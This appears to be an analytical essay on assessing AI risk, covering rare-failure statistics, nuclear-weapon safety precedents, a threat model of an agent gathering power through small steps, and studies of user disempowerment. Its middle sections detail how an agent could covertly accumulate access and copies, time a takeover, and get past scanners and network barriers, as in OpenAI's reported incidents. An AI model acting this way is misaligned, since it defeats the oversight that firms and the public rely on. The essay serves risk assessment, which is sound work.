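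To support the claim about the surroundings, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in an offline datacentre and reset the datacentre after perhaps 12 hours of work. Taking it offline reduces the damage from any one act, and the reset limits how many acts the agent can coordinate. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements and keep to topics on which they expect human judges to have less systematic bias. But the agent's reports still leave the datacentre, so a slant repeated across a hundred reports could build up in the company's research despite the resets. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case this way, and they treat high-stakes uses as a further problem.

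### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Drug researchers call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, which says that after n trials without an event, the upper bound is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

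If people then use the model 10 million times, the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 failures. At $10 each, they would cost $30,000, which is trivial for a product of that size. The same result is unacceptable if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The developer can't easily fix this by testing more. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10 million would pass the 10,000-trial test 99.9% of the time, but would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10 million uses. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of 1 in 1 billion, and the developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure to support the claim that the rate is that low.

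The value of clean trials also depends on how well the tester can recognise a failure. When a study reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Duration matters a great deal for cumulative harm, because even ten thousand hour-long tests do not test a two-year plan.

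The $10 failures can also matter, because errors in the same direction add up. Suppose the ministry's system makes 3,000 payment errors of $10. If overpayments and underpayments are equally likely, they mostly cancel, and the net effect on the budget is typically about $550. If every error is an underpayment, claimants lose $30,000. With a hundred times as many errors, the typical net effect of random errors grows only tenfold, to about $5,500, while the loss from consistent underpayment grows a hundredfold, to $3 million. An assessor therefore needs to know the direction of small errors as well as their rate.

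When a model passes every test, a tester can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each test query, the chance that a model would give an unwanted answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses have a small chance of getting such an answer. The team extrapolated from the ten highest of these chances in a small test to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

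Jones and colleagues distinguish the risk from the worst query from the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds. If the queries succeed independently with chances p₁, …, pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when every p is low if there are enough queries, as with the model that fails once in 10 million uses. However, their "worst" query is the worst of those sampled from one source, and a determined attacker will write queries unlike any of them. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, to far fewer queries than a popular model receives in a day.

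### Nuclear-weapon safety as a precedent

Nuclear-weapon designers have faced the decisive-act problem for decades. One accidental detonation would be a catastrophe that years of safe storage would not make up for. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that one bomb had four safety mechanisms, and that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives.

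At the time, different agencies stated the odds of an accidental detonation in different ways. Some assumed that a crash had already happened, while others included the chance of the crash in the figure. It was often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for US nuclear weapons, sent a letter that settled the matter. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces its wording. The Walske criteria, with the related rule on explosives, are:

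- In normal storage and operation, before the weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

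The limit for accidents is the most useful model for an AI assessment because it assumes that a crash has happened, so an engineer can't meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. The equivalent for the grid would limit the chance that the agent opens the breakers after receiving the worst possible instruction, regardless of the thousands of harmless instructions it also receives.

Nobody can check such figures by testing whole weapons, since under the rule of three it would take three million trials without a failure to support a rate of one in a million. Wolfgang describes how engineers put two safety systems in series, each with a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, and 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the claim. Weaver stresses that the rates can be multiplied only if the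 failures are truly independent, which is harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. The engineers also chose parts that fail safely. A "strong link" switch passes the arming signal only after it receives a pattern extremely unlikely to occur by accident. A "weak link" is a part that the bomb needs to detonate, and it melts in a fire before the strong link fails.

The two-person rule applies a similar idea to people. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. Distance can help enforce the rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to operate at the same time.

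Much of this transfers poorly to AI. The designers of a warhead have one event to prevent and can define it in pounds of TNT, whereas nobody can list all the harmful outputs of a general-purpose agent. Engineers can also cut a warhead off from nearly every signal because it sits idle until it is used, but an agent has to act to be useful. If an agent takes 10 million actions, a lifetime risk limit of one in a billion allows each action a risk of only one in ten quadrillion.

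A further difficulty is that two copies of one model are not as independent as two people, because an input that fools one copy will probably fool the other. Copies can also cooperate, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A human reviewer might not meet the standard either, if they approve hundreds of requests a day or don't understand what the agent is asking for. Unlike a fire or a lightning strike, an agent can also try to persuade its reviewer.

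The record also shows that meeting a limit is harder than writing it down. Weaver reports that in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new safety design, only half of the weapons in the US stockpile had it. Developers replace AI models far more often than governments replace warheads, so they would have to repeat much of the safety work for each new model.

### The single software flaw as a precedent

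A flaw in a computer program is a closer match in one respect, because someone may be searching for the worst input. A login program might let in anyone who types one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, so 10,000 random tests have practically no chance of finding it. The program's average failure rate is almost zero, but an attacker who reads the code and finds the number can get in every time, on every machine that runs the program.

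Security engineers judge a program by the worst an attacker could make it do, however well it serves ordinary users. Anyone assessing a single decisive act can apply the same standard directly, and should assume that whoever wants the harmful output will look for the input that produces it.

The comparison does not extend to repairs. An engineer can fix a flaw in ordinary code by changing specific lines, then confirm that the secret number no longer works and send the correction to every user. A language model's tendency to give a harmful answer is spread across its internal numerical settings and may appear only some of the time. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, an attacker who repeats it 5,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Blocking that wording leaves other wordings to try, much as OpenAI's July 2026 repair of its package store left other holes open to its agents.

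An ordinary software flaw also does nothing until somebody uses it, while an AI agent might find the harmful action and carry it out itself. Most software flaws give an intruder access but don't cause a catastrophe on their own. The intruder may use that access immediately or keep it for a year, so the assessor has to state both the worst single act and the worst sequence of acts that could follow the break-in.

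## Modelling a single AI agent that gathers power in small steps

A threat model for an agent that gathers power gradually has four parts: the agent's goal, the resources it gathers along the way, the size of its steps, and the point after which it no longer needs to hide. In the example of an AI agent that runs purchasing at a logistics firm, the goal is to control the firm's money and machines. Assessors will seldom know an agent's goal, but they can describe it broadly because money and access help with almost any large goal. The resources need a more detailed description, since people at the firm can count them.

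| What the agent gathers | A small step | What the firm can count |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Opens an account with a new supplier | Spending the agent can commit without a signature |
| Access | Requests one more permission | Systems it can change, directly or through other programs |
| Trust | Handles a month of orders without a mistake | Share of its requests that people approve without reading |
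| Copies | Stores its working files on an outside server | Places from which somebody could restart it |
| Dependence | Takes over a task from staff | Days the firm could operate with the agent switched off |

These counts measure how far a plan to gather power would have got if there were one, but they don't prove that one exists. An honest agent that does good work also earns trust and takes over tasks, so in its first months it may look exactly like an agent with a patient plan.

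Copies of an agent are easy to miscount. Many agents run on a model that stays on its developer's computers, so saving an agent's notes to an outside server doesn't copy the agent itself. But the notes could let a new session continue the plan from where the last one stopped.

### Salami tactics

The largest step an agent can safely take depends on what the firm will tolerate. Political scientists have studied the same question between rival states. They use the term *salami tactics* for taking a large prize in slices, each too small to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party.

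In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling attributes the idea of advancing in small steps to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades at the same depth, then a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

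The child succeeds because "in the water" has no exact meaning. Schelling argues that most commitments between states are vague in the same way. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every government will ignore some trespassing, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. An intruder can find out by trespassing and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the trespass becomes a precedent. An AI agent could test a manager in the same way by requesting more access than a task needs, then apologizing for the mistake and withdrawing the request if she questions it. The excuse would be believable because software often makes mistakes.

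Maass defines salami tactics as the repeated use of small *faits accomplis* to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A *fait accompli* is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. One of his two main cases is the American annexation of Florida from Spain. In 1810, President Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed the district a month later. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, and President Monroe told Spain that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain agreed to cede Florida in 1819.

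Spanish leaders saw what was happening and called the American conduct "Machiavellian", but they gave way because they could have lost the rest of their collapsing empire in a war. A defender may therefore let a step pass because it doesn't notice the step, or because it notices but decides that responding would be worse than letting it pass. Better monitoring helps only in the first case. A manager may know that the purchasing agent holds too many permissions and still not want to halt deliveries for a week while somebody removes them.

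Small seizures are common between states. Maass cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that, since the First World War, governments have gained land through faits accomplis about nine times as often as through threats. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book, reports that large conquests have declined since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have continued.

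These figures describe governments, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI agent is to behave this way. Maass also chose his cases because they fit his model closely, so they illustrate it more than they test it. Still, the grey areas suggest where to look. At the logistics firm, they might be test servers that no department owns or shared accounts with unwritten rules. The firm is also worse placed than Spain in one respect, because rival states expect small gains to lead to larger ones, while few managers think of their purchasing software as a rival.

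### A worked case

Suppose a defender holds something worth 100, each slice the AI takes is worth 5, and the defender loses 8 by responding. A defender that judges each slice by itself never responds, because it would lose 8 to save 5. After 20 slices it has lost all 100, even though each decision not to respond looked sensible.

A defender that keeps a running total has lost 5 after the first slice and does nothing. After the second slice it has lost 10, which is more than the 8 it would lose by responding, so it responds. Under this rule, its loss to slices can never exceed 13, the sum of those 8 and one more slice. An agent that knows the rule could take one slice and stop, but it would gain only 5.

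Maass gives a formula that shows why the two defenders differ. The defender gives way when

r > v(i + x),

where r is the cost of responding, v is the chance that the response reverses the loss, i is the size of the slice, and x is the further loss the defender expects if it gives way. The defender who judges slices singly has set x to zero, so with v at 1 it compares 8 with 5. A defender who knew the whole plan would set x to 95, compare 8 with 100, and respond to the first slice.

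If we don't know x, we can use the running total instead, taking past slices as a sign of future ones. That sign is the reason to respond at the second slice. If the 10 already lost is gone for good, giving up 8 won't recover it, but it may be well worth giving up 8 to protect the other 90.

A defender doesn't need much suspicion to justify acting early. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that the intruder will go on to take everything. Then x is 95q, and responding to the first slice makes sense once q is above about 3%. The purchasing agent is a harder case because the firm loses nothing if the request is honest. It loses 100 if the request is part of a plan, so it should act when q is above 8%. At that level of suspicion, about eleven in twelve responses would be to honest requests, and managers who have repeatedly disrupted their own deliveries for nothing may stop responding.

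### How the running total fails

The case assumes that one intruder takes all the slices, that the defender sees and can measure each one, that the defender always loses 8 by responding, and that a response works. Any of these assumptions could be false for an AI agent.

Ambiguity makes the manager's total grow too slowly. If she thinks each odd request has a 40% chance of being deliberate, she might count it as a loss of 2 instead of 5. Her total then passes 8 only at the fifth request, when the firm has lost 25. She should raise the 40% as odd requests accumulate, but she can do that only if she remembers the earlier ones. If she accepts each explanation in full, her total stays at zero.

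If the firm reviews the agent's permissions every January, approves the current set as the new baseline, and counts only later additions, the total restarts at zero each year. If the agent takes one slice a year, the firm will never count a total above 5. The firm can avoid this by comparing today's permissions with those the agent had on its first day, or with those its tasks require.

The cost of responding can also rise, because with each slice the firm hands over another task that it would have to take back. If each slice adds 3 to the cost, the firm's total loss first exceeds it at the fifth slice, with 25 lost. If each slice adds 5, the cost is always 8 more than the total loss, so a defender can keep perfect records and still lose everything.

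Maass advises governments to lower the cost of responding by preparing less drastic responses than war, such as sanctions. The firm could similarly let managers suspend one permission without switching off the whole agent. If that lowers the cost of responding from 8 to 4, even a manager who judges each slice on its own will act on the first one.

Schelling suggests another remedy for vague commitments. A country that can't build a reliable trip-wire along its whole border may do about as well, in the long run, with an occasional booby trap placed at random. The firm's equivalent would be to investigate one request in ten thoroughly, chosen at random. If investigators always recognise a bad request, the AI would get through twenty steps undetected only 12% of the time. If they recognise half of the bad requests they investigate, it would do so 36% of the time.

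### When the agent no longer needs to hide

Some of what an agent gathers changes the defender's calculation. Dependence on the agent raises r, because switching it off does more damage. Copies of the agent lower v, because switching it off may not work. Trust lowers x, because the defender doesn't expect worse to follow. Money and access help the agent by making its next step easier or opening up new ones.

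Rearranging Maass's formula shows that a defender will let through any step smaller than r/v − x. The numbers below are invented and assume a trusting defender who expects no further losses (x = 0).

| Time | Cost of responding (r) | Chance that it works (v) | Largest step that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| After one year | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| After two years | 40 | 30% | 133 |

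The steps in a patient plan therefore don't have to stay small. An assessor who writes "each step is minor" should state what the steps are being compared with, because a step that would have caused alarm in the first month could pass easily in the second year. By the end of the second year, the largest step that passes exceeds the whole prize of 100. Even a defender who knew the entire plan would give way, because a 30% chance of saving 100 is worth less than the 40 the defender would lose by resisting.

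After that point the agent no longer needs to hide, and the threat model should describe the point in terms somebody can check. For the purchasing agent, it might be the day the firm can no longer run its deliveries for a week without the agent, or the day the agent can pay for computing that the firm doesn't control.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on whose losses are counted. If the agent could use the firm's machines to black out a power grid, the public might lose 10,000, and a response costing 40 would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success. But the manager who decides is likely to count only the firm's losses, so someone who represents the public needs the power to order a response before the firm would choose to make one.

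#### Bostrom's covert preparation

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his description of a possible AI takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and rapidly becomes far more capable. In the third phase, *covert preparation*, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be well behaved and, if necessary, escapes human control. In the fourth, *overt implementation*, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

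In this account, the agent gradually gathers power as the first stage of a decisive act, as the purchasing agent does when it collects access for two years and then attacks the power grid in one night.

Bostrom's AI has what he calls superpowers, which the purchasing agent lacks. They are in fields such as hacking, social manipulation and making money, and each one substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI like that might need very little preparation. A weaker one would have to gather more power before it could act openly, so it would take more steps and people would have more chances to notice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. If he is right, a takeover would be harder, but slow accumulation would be a larger part of any attempt, because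 intelligence alone wouldn't give an AI control.

Readers discussing the chapter disagreed about whether people would tolerate the accumulation. One worried about a trading system that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it let a single trader become so dominant. People could plausibly react to a running total of money in this way because banks and exchanges record who owns what, but nobody keeps comparable records of trust or dependence.

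The agent might also never attack openly. Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, since turning off the water and electricity works as well and doesn't provoke a violent response. Similarly, an agent that a firm depends on could carry out orders a little more slowly for any manager who asks awkward questions. It could keep control this way for years without any single act that an investigator would call an attack, and an assessor who models only a final strike would miss it.

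### Would an AI wait?

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an AI might lose little by waiting decades to act, because it doesn't age. Meanwhile, it could gather resources, earn trust and become part of power grids, finance, healthcare and government. By the time it acted, people would depend on it so heavily that they could hardly resist.

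An AI model may not last for the decades that gathering power in small steps could take. Its developer could retrain it, which might change its goals, or replace it with a newer model. A rival AI could gain control of the same resources first. People also get another chance each month to notice that the steps are connected. An agent that expects to be gone by next year has a reason to act now, even if it will probably fail.

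A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an agent would succeed with probability p if it acted now and with probability q if it acted in t years. Let s be its chance of surviving each year with its goals and position intact. If failing and being replaced are equally bad for its aims, waiting is better when

sᵗ × q > p.

If s is 50% and t is two years, sᵗ is 25%, so waiting is worthwhile only if it more than quadruples the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 5% chance today would need more than a 20% chance in two years.

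An AI could respond by copying itself, because the developer can't retrain a copy it can't reach. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes an AI that hides compressed copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. This scenario is hypothetical. Copies would raise s, but making them is another step that somebody might detect, and a copy made today might have to compete with much stronger models in two years.

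An agent has a stronger reason to wait if its successor will have nearly the same goals and can take over what it has gathered, because replacement would then do little harm to the plan. If the agent values a successor's success 80% as much as its own, the 25% in the calculation becomes 25% + (75% × 80%) = 85%, and an agent with a 5% chance of success today would wait if the later chance were above 5.9%. An assessor's estimate of how patient a model would be therefore depends heavily on how much of the model's goals carries over to the next version, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

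The last reply is that success may become more likely with time. Yampolskiy assumes this when he says that decades of positioning would wear down human resistance. Success could instead become less likely if developers get better at monitoring agents, or if firms keep the ability to work without them. A bad failure could also make waiting more attractive, because it might lead developers to change every later model as well.

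All of this assumes an agent that cares about results years away. If developers reward a model for tasks that last hours or days, training may not lead it to form such long-term aims. It could still learn to routinely take more access than each task needs. Its access would then accumulate even without a plan, and the counts at the start of the threat model would rise.

It makes sense to model the pathway twice, once with an early attempt at poor odds and once with a late attempt at good odds. An impatient agent would probably leave failed attempts for investigators to study. A patient agent can be expected to behave well for years, so a long clean record is weak evidence about whether it has a plan. Frequent retraining pushes agents towards acting early. That is usually an improvement, because the agent will have gathered less power, but it doesn't help if the agent's job already gives it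 control of an electricity grid.

### What long-running agents have done so far

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a general-purpose model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods. When this model hit a restriction on what it could reach, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user.

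In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and its user told it to post the results only to an internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that should have kept it off the internet, then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In Maass's terms, this was a fait accompli with v close to zero. The result was harmless, but nobody could undo its disclosure.

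In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the scanner and said, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it, and then restored limited access.

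Both cases involve the kind of persistence that gradual accumulation needs, but over far less time than the two years one agent takes to carry out the plan at the logistics firm. The only duration OpenAI gives for an incident is one hour. It writes that a long-running model's actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but this describes how long such models can work rather than how long any of them pursued a forbidden aim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept up shared projects for several days, but hundreds of them did so together by leaving each other notes.

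The model also had different aims. It broke rules to finish tasks people had given it, and OpenAI doesn't report that it stored up money, copies or access for later use. Some of the rule-breaking may have come from poor memory. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A model that forgets instructions within one run would probably struggle to keep a secret plan for two years without notes. The same training could make keeping such a plan easier, though OpenAI presents no evidence either way.

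OpenAI is also reporting on its own model, and it doesn't say how many sessions it ran or what share of them went wrong. It says only that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions when it replayed some of the earlier situations. It saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but how much that shows depends on the number of sessions. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 with a rate of up to 0.01%.

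OpenAI judged all the actions that the new safeguards missed in the replay to be of low severity. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began to explore its user's other machines. It also tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. "Low severity" is a fair description of this as a single act. The grade is less useful for tracking patient accumulation than a record of what access the model had afterwards, whether it kept any of that access once the task was over, and whether a later session used it.

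## Estimating harm that builds up without anyone intending it

A record of each AI system's access could expose a purchasing agent's plan, but it would show nothing wrong at the benefits ministry, where no system is gathering anything. To estimate unintended aggregate harm, an assessor has to start from one small effect and work out what many repetitions of it add up to:

1. Name the small effect.
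2. Measure its rate, meaning the share of uses in which it occurs.
3. Multiply the rate by the volume of use.
4. Correct for correlation, because copies of one model make the same error everywhere.
5. Correct for feedback, because today's cases can make tomorrow's more or less common.
6. Correct for recovery, because some effects fade and others last.

It is easy to pick the wrong effect to measure. At the ministry, the letters improve while the caseworkers lose practice. Counting mistakes in the letters would miss that loss, so an inspector should count the claims that each caseworker still decides without help.

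### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a different small effect. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards, so the team mainly rated the potential for each of these problems:

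- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In a severe case, the user does this systematically.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner. In a severe case, the user does this across many areas of life.

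They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each scale as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

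Sharma and colleagues scaled two of their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. They consider this volume conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. The last two rows below multiply their other figures by the same volume.

| What the study measured | Share of conversations | Conversations a day, at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
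| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The rate depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. An assessor therefore can't apply the 0.076% to a companionship app. Sharma and colleagues also expect rates to differ substantially between companies' models.

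Errors in the ratings could change the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. The 0.076% rate represents about 1,140 conversations in the sample, so chance alone would move it by only about 6% either way. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but when a category is this rare, even rare mistakes can greatly change its estimated rate. If the model wrongly rated 5 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, the true figure would be about 26,000 a day instead of 76,000. The first screening could also have made the estimate too low, because it missed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. If it missed severe cases at the same rate as the others, the true figure would be about 84,000. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

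#### What the product does not show

The 76,000 figure is a count of conversations, not of people who suffered lasting harm. One person could have had several of these conversations, and many users may have ignored what the AI told them.

The figures for actual distortion come closer to measuring harm. They count conversations in which, for example, a user reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message that the AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because users may never notice the problem or may not return to mention it. They found no signs of actual value judgment distortion, but they don't conclude that it never happens. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how long any effect lasted.

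### Correcting for correlation

Correlated errors can make widespread failure far more likely without changing the average number of errors. Suppose 1,000 benefits offices meet a new type of claim, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If caseworkers decide independently, about ten offices will get it wrong, and an appeals court can see that those ten differ from the rest. If every office follows the same AI model, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, which would leave the court with no correct decision to compare against. The expected number of offices that get it wrong is ten in both cases.

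Even weak correlation matters when errors would otherwise cancel. Suppose n payments each have a typical error of s, too high as often as too low, and any two errors have a correlation of c. The typical size of the net error is

s × √(n + n(n − 1)c).

For a million payments with a typical error of $10, the net error is about $10,000 if the errors are independent. If the correlation c between any two errors is only 0.01, the net error is about $1 million.

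Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so their rates largely describe one model, and a new version could change all of them at once. The distorted beliefs still varied. Most often, the AI emphatically agreed with something the user already believed. One user might become more convinced that the police were watching them, and another that they were a prophet. Errors like these wouldn't push a whole population towards one belief, although they could make it harder for people to agree on facts. A model with a slight political slant would push in the same direction across millions of conversations, each of which would seem harmless.

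### Correcting for recovery and feedback

If new cases arrive at a steady rate, the number of cases at any one time is the number of new cases a day multiplied by the average length of a case in days. At 48,000 new cases of reality distortion a day, there would be 336,000 cases at any time if each lasted a week and 17.5 million if each lasted a year. If the effect never faded, the total would grow by 17.5 million every year. The total therefore depends mostly on duration, which the study didn't measure. The one hint in the study is that most users who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

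Feedback makes duration even more important. Suppose every 100 existing cases lead to two new ones each day, perhaps because people who hold a false belief return for more confirmation or persuade a friend. This rate is invented. If D is the average duration in days and b is the number of further cases that each case causes per day, the total settles at

new cases a day / (1/D − b).

| Average duration | Cases at any time without feedback | Cases at any time with feedback (b = 0.02) |
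|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |
| 45 days | 2.2 million | 21.6 million |
| 50 days | 2.4 million | No upper limit |

If each case lasts 50 days, it causes one more before it ends, so the total keeps growing until something else changes. An assessor should find out whether b × D, the number of new cases each case causes, is close to 1 before trying to estimate the rate more exactly.

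Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. However, the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

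Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer who trained on those ratings could make the next model worse, which is an instance of Paul Christiano's concern about training AI systems on whatever is easy to measure. The team tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Developers can also use feedback to reduce harm, by measuring a problem and training against it.

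At the ministry, delegation encourages more delegation and is slow to reverse. A caseworker who decides fewer claims gets slower at deciding them, so delegating more of them looks more attractive. Handing a task to an AI system may take a day, while training somebody to take it back may take two years.

The Anthropic rates don't cover this loss of skill, because Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also distinguish their subject from the society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and co-authors call gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if no conversation misled anybody. To assess the ministry, we need a measure of who actually makes the decisions.

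### RAND's model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research institute RAND, propose such a measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree, and it is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

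Take a panel of five people who decide benefits appeals by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people could lose control:

- *Human disenfranchisement*: automation removes people from the decision. If the ministry automates the easy appeals and cuts the panel to three people, any two of them can decide what remains.
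- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems join the deciding group. If they take two of the five seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI system, and the people can decide alone only if all three agree. With a third seat, the AI systems could outvote the people.
- *AI agenda control*: an AI system shapes the options that people see. If it shortlists three of twenty possible remedies, all five people keep their votes but can't choose any of the other seventeen.

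An assessor who only counted votes would miss agenda control. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. An assessor also needs to know who is in that coalition, because it could include everyone. For example, a jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, which contains all twelve jurors.

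Boudreaux would track how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. The override rate is hard to interpret alone because it falls both when the AI improves and when people stop checking. The ministry could tell these causes apart by planting errors. If caseworkers caught 40 of 50 planted errors last year and 15 of 50 this year, they are checking less carefully, whether or not the AI has improved.

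Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas and regular checks on whether an organisation could return decisions to people. Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be unable to: the AI systems might not give power back, people might have lost the skills, and removing the systems from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The model defines what to measure but includes no measurements. In June 2026, RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply it.

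### Why nobody stops

Boudreaux observes that each delegation might make perfect sense even though millions of them leave no human really deciding anything. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in markets as the "tyranny of small decisions". A hundred consumers might each choose option x and together cause a large change in what the market provides. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn points out that the same consumers might have voted against that change if anyone had asked them. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people choose.

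The website Living Economics explains the argument with railways. Travellers choose between the cars, planes and trains that exist, but never whether some of the money spent on roads and airports should have gone into better trains. Only a government can offer that choice, and it often fails to.

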